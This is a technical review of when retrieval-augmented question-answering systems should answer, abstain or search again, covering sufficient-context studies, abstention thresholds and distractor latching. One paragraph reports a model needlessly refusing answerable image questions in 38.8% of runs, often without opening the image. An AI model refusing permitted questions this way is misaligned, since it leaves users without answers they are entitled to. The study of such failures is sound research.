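Some questions will reach the reader without the evidence needed to answer them, however well a developer filters passages or trains the reader. The system can then answer from parametric knowledge, abstain, or search again. To choose well, it has to estimate whether the passages support an answer and how likely the reader is to be right.

### What counts as sufficient context

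Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the first of these estimates in *Sufficient Context*. A question Q and a set of passages C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C.

The definition of sufficient context does not mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions, and a passage can be false and still be sufficient. The false statement "Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1819" is sufficient context for a question about his birth year, while a passage only about his son Robert is not. The passages must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence that says Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

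A language model can judge whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer a question. On 115 deliberately difficult cases that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time when its prompt included one worked example. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer gave the right judgement 81% of the time, but a live system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answer.

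### Do models abstain when they should?

Models did poorly in early tests of abstention. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) told models to reply "unanswerable" if they could not find the answer in the passages. On questions from Natural Questions whose top five passages lacked the answer, Llama-2-7B still gave a wrong answer 96% of the time and GPT-4o mini 54%. Gemma did better, but it also refused 29% of the questions whose passages contained the answer.

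Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was desirable, because retrieval had supplied answers the models lacked. But with insufficient context, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time, because they recalled the answer, guessed between a few options, or filled a gap in the passages from memory. A system that refused every question with insufficient context would lose those correct answers.

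Those models date from 2024, and more recent results are mixed. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features added after the search collection ended. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives, but the passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. In 38 of 40 configurations (each a model with its thinking mode on or off), retrieving five passages made the model more likely to respond that it lacked the answer. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at this.

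This finding seems to contradict the earlier one because the two studies measured different things. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on questions that all had answers, whereas Thakur and colleagues counted them only on questions the models should not have been able to answer. When a model replied that copper horse armor does not exist, Thakur and colleagues did not count that as an abstention, because the model had no basis for the claim.

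Some of the newest models have the opposite fault and abstain on questions that can be answered. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs when the evidence was insufficient. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on answerable questions about what an image shows, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Needless refusals are therefore not limited to small models like those in the MuninAI comparison, although this test did not involve retrieved text.

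### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Because neither sufficiency nor the model's confidence is reliable alone, Joren and colleagues combined them with logistic regression. The rule can be written as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂c)),

where s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and c is the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The developer fits the three β values on questions with known answers, and the system abstains when the result is below a threshold.

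Suppose the fitted values are −2, 1.5 and 3, and the reader is 80% confident. The estimated chance of a correct answer is 87% with sufficient context and 60% without it. With a threshold of 73%, the system would answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

The combined rule raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 27B gained nothing on MuSiQue, where the fitted rule gave sufficiency no weight. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models to say "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

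### Why instructions fail against a plausible falsehood

A developer can also simply instruct the reader to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this in August 2026 on three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five passages per question in each of four conditions:

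- Supportive: all five places held gold passages, repeated where necessary.
- Degraded: three places held gold passages and two held hard distractors.
- Missing: all five passages were hard distractors.
- Misleading: one gold passage had its answer replaced with a false one, and the other four passages were hard distractors.

The last condition covers only 532 questions, because a program could not make a clean replacement for the rest.

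A short instruction to abstain if the context lacked enough information almost entirely stopped the models from answering from hard distractors. They answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. In the misleading condition, however, they answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. The table shows the averages for five methods. The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly under the plain abstention instruction, so that instruction's entry there is zero by definition.

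| Method | Answered, misleading passage | Answered, gold passages | Correct answers lost, gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the unaided answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check for passages that contradict the unaided answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

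The instruction fails because the model checks whether the context contains enough information, and a passage with a plausible but false answer passes that check. Such a passage meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so reasoning step by step about the same question helps very little.

The models also had little chance of telling a well-made false passage from a gold one, because they could answer only 12% of these questions unaided, the prompt told them to use only the context, and no other passage contained the correct answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a consistent result from a pilot on questions that the passages only partly cover, where the right response is to answer some parts and decline others.

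The last two methods in the table also ask the model the question without passages. If the model gives a confident answer that conflicts with the passages, the system abstains. This catches more falsehoods, but it also rejects passages that correct the model's mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is one of the main reasons for using retrieval.

### Screening for conflicts first

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) uses separate models to detect misleading evidence and missing evidence. The Sieve, a 149-million-parameter classifier, reads the question and all the passages. If it estimates at least a 50% chance that misleading passages are mixed with the gold ones, the system abstains. Otherwise the passages go to the Sage, an 8-billion-parameter reader fine-tuned to answer or reply that the evidence is missing.

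The table shows the share of cases in which each system either answered correctly when the evidence was clean or abstained when the evidence was missing or mixed with misleading text.

| Question set | Source of passages | Untrained reader | Fine-tuned reader alone | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | Google search | 10.2% | 66.4% | 79.6% |
| RealtimeQA | Google search | 22.5% | 53.5% | 80.2% |
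| MedQA | Medical abstracts | 32.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| AstroQA | Astronomy abstracts | 21.8% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| BioASQ | Medical abstracts | 33.3% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| NQ-wiki | Wikipedia | 15.4% | 79.2% | 63.8% |
| WebQ | Wikipedia | 11.0% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| RAG-Bench | Wikipedia | 12.5% | 39.7% | 36.8% |

The headline gain of 69.4 percentage points is over the untrained reader on NQ-google. The fine-tuned reader alone did better than the system on all three Wikipedia sets, perhaps because the Sieve's original training examples came from Google search results. Developers should therefore test such a classifier on their own documents. The researchers adapted the Sieve to specialist fields with fewer than 200 examples each.

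The scoring also favours abstention, because a correct answer from a mixed set of passages counts as a failure. In MisleadQA, hard distractors rarely misled a reader that also had the gold passage, so refusing every mixed set would lose many correct answers. To remedy this, Won and colleagues remove each of the five documents in turn, run the Sieve again, and send the cleaned set to the reader. For the 113 NQ-google cases the Sieve had flagged, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%.

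The Sieve looks for passages that conflict with the gold evidence. The study did not test Setiawan's misleading condition, in which a false passage appears without a gold passage to contradict it.

### Setting an abstention threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let V be the value of a correct answer and W the cost of a wrong one. Let R be the extra cost of a needless refusal, such as the time a user spends looking elsewhere. A refusal costs nothing if the answer would have been wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, answering is worth pV − (1 − p)W on average and refusing is worth −pR. The system should answer when

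p > W / (V + W + R).

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs 4, and a needless refusal costs 0.5. The threshold is 4/5.5, or 73%. To check it, a developer could run the system on 100 questions with known answers and group them by estimated probability, with these invented results:

| Estimated probability | Questions | Answers that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 40 | 38 |
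| About 75% | 20 | 15 |
| About 50% | 20 | 10 |
| About 20% | 20 | 4 |

Answering only the top two groups gives 53 correct answers, 7 wrong ones and 14 needless refusals, for 53 − 28 − 7 = 18 points. Answering only the top group gives 15.5 points, answering the top three gives −7, and answering everything gives −65.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 1 point, the threshold falls to 40% and answering is best for the top three groups. If the penalty is 20 points, as it might be for advice on drug doses, the threshold rises to 93% and answering is best only for the top group.

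This works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate. A proper test needs several hundred questions like those users ask, including some paired with false passages, because a sufficiency score will not flag them.

### When another search is worthwhile

Under the original scoring, refusing a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer is worth −0.25 points. Suppose another search has a 40% chance of finding evidence that raises this probability to 95%, making an answer worth 0.75 points. If a failed search changes nothing, the expected value of searching is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 points, which is 0.40 more than refusing immediately. The search is therefore worthwhile if the time and computing it uses are valued at less than 0.40 points.

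Repeated search helps most when the system needs one fact before it can look for the next. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that each need one to four linked facts, in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (January 2026). The models could search up to five times. When a search did not settle the question, they wrote a partial answer and a new query. Average accuracy was 37.2% with no passages, 69.1% with all gold passages supplied at once, and 80.9% with repeated search.

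Much of the advantage of repeated search over gold passages seems to come from reasoning. With gold passages, GPT-4o had to reply immediately and wrote about 10 tokens, compared with about 449 during repeated search. When the researchers let it reason step by step over the gold passages, its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, compared with 82.0% for repeated search. For two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning also closed about four fifths of the gap. Repeated search still led by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three cases.

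Searching again can do harm when the collection does not contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues allowed models up to two more searches, and in 30 of 40 configurations this made them less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, probably because the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of them.

A system that searches repeatedly needs a good stopping rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop searching even after judging their results useless. Disabling the search tool after five useless results made stopping depend on the evidence. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar method that ends the search after several unhelpful results in a row. In MuninAI, Fischer and colleagues require the reading agent to quote a supporting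 sentence or abstain.

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks each required fact separately. A model writes the claims needed to answer the question, and a small verifier then compares them with every retrieved sentence. The search stops only when every claim has a match. The check can also detect searches that end too early. On 511 HotpotQA questions where an agent had stopped without matching every claim, making it continue raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. In these tests, the evidence was always available and the claims came from the dataset's annotations. Claims a model wrote from the question alone were less accurate.

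### Searches that lock onto the wrong subject

A system asked for the name of Abraham Lincoln's father-in-law has to identify Lincoln's wife, Mary Todd Lincoln, and then her father, Robert Todd. But the wife of Lincoln's son Robert was also called Mary Lincoln. If the first search returns a page about her, the system might look up her father and answer "James Harlan", and each later search would return accurate information about the wrong family.

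Astaraki and colleagues call it a distractor latch when a model locks onto a wrong but similar subject. In their chemistry test, the share of questions affected was lowest for GPT-5 (11.1%) and highest for Mistral Large (24.2%). On questions the models could not answer unaided, average accuracy was 30.9% in runs with a distractor latch and 84.8% in runs without one.

The researchers identified these runs afterwards by comparing the retrieved text with the known steps to the answer. A live system does not have those steps, but it could check whether each new query keeps a key name from the previous partial answer. This can catch a search that drifts, but it would miss a locked search, which keeps repeating the wrong name.

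A live system should instead compare each step with the original question. In the Lincoln example, it would need a passage stating that Abraham Lincoln married the woman whose father it is looking up. The claims in HALT could be used for this check, since a page about Robert's wife would not match the claim about Abraham's wife. However, Roh and Han did not test the method on locked searches. A developer could also start a second search from the original question without the earlier notes. If the two searches lead to different people, the system should check the link again or abstain.

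The 53.9-point difference in accuracy does not show how much harm locking causes, because the model may lock more often on hard questions, which it is more likely to get wrong anyway. Suppose a model answers 90% of 800 easy questions and 30% of 200 hard ones correctly, whether or not it locks. If it locks on 2% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, accuracy is 37% in locked runs and 84% in the others. Locking has no effect on accuracy in this example, but the gap is still 47 points, almost as large as the real one.

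The study gives some reason to suspect such a bias. Newer reasoning models tended to leave the hardest questions for later searches, and longer searches give a model more chances to lock. Missing evidence can also cause locking, because a retriever that cannot find the right subject will keep returning similar ones. The definition of locking adds to the problem, since a run that quickly recovers from a wrong turn may never count as locked.

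Researchers could measure the effect by running the same questions many times and, in a random half of the runs, adding a passage about a similar but wrong subject to the first search results. The difference in accuracy between the two halves would show the total harm from that passage, and the share of runs that then locked would help show how much of that harm came from locking.
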